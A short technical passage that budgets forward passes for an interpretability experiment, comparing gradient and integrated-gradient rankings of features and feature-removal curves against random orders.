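Suppose an experimenter can run the equivalent of 1,000 forward passes on an example with 500 active features. Ranking the features by a single gradient takes 2 to 3 of these, and ranking them by integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 100 to 150. Removing, one at a time, each feature in the top 100 of either list takes at most 200 more. Both lists are useful because a redundant feature can have a gradient of zero, which would keep it off a list made from one gradient. About 650 passes remain, enough to measure the ranked curve and about 60 random orders at ten values of k.
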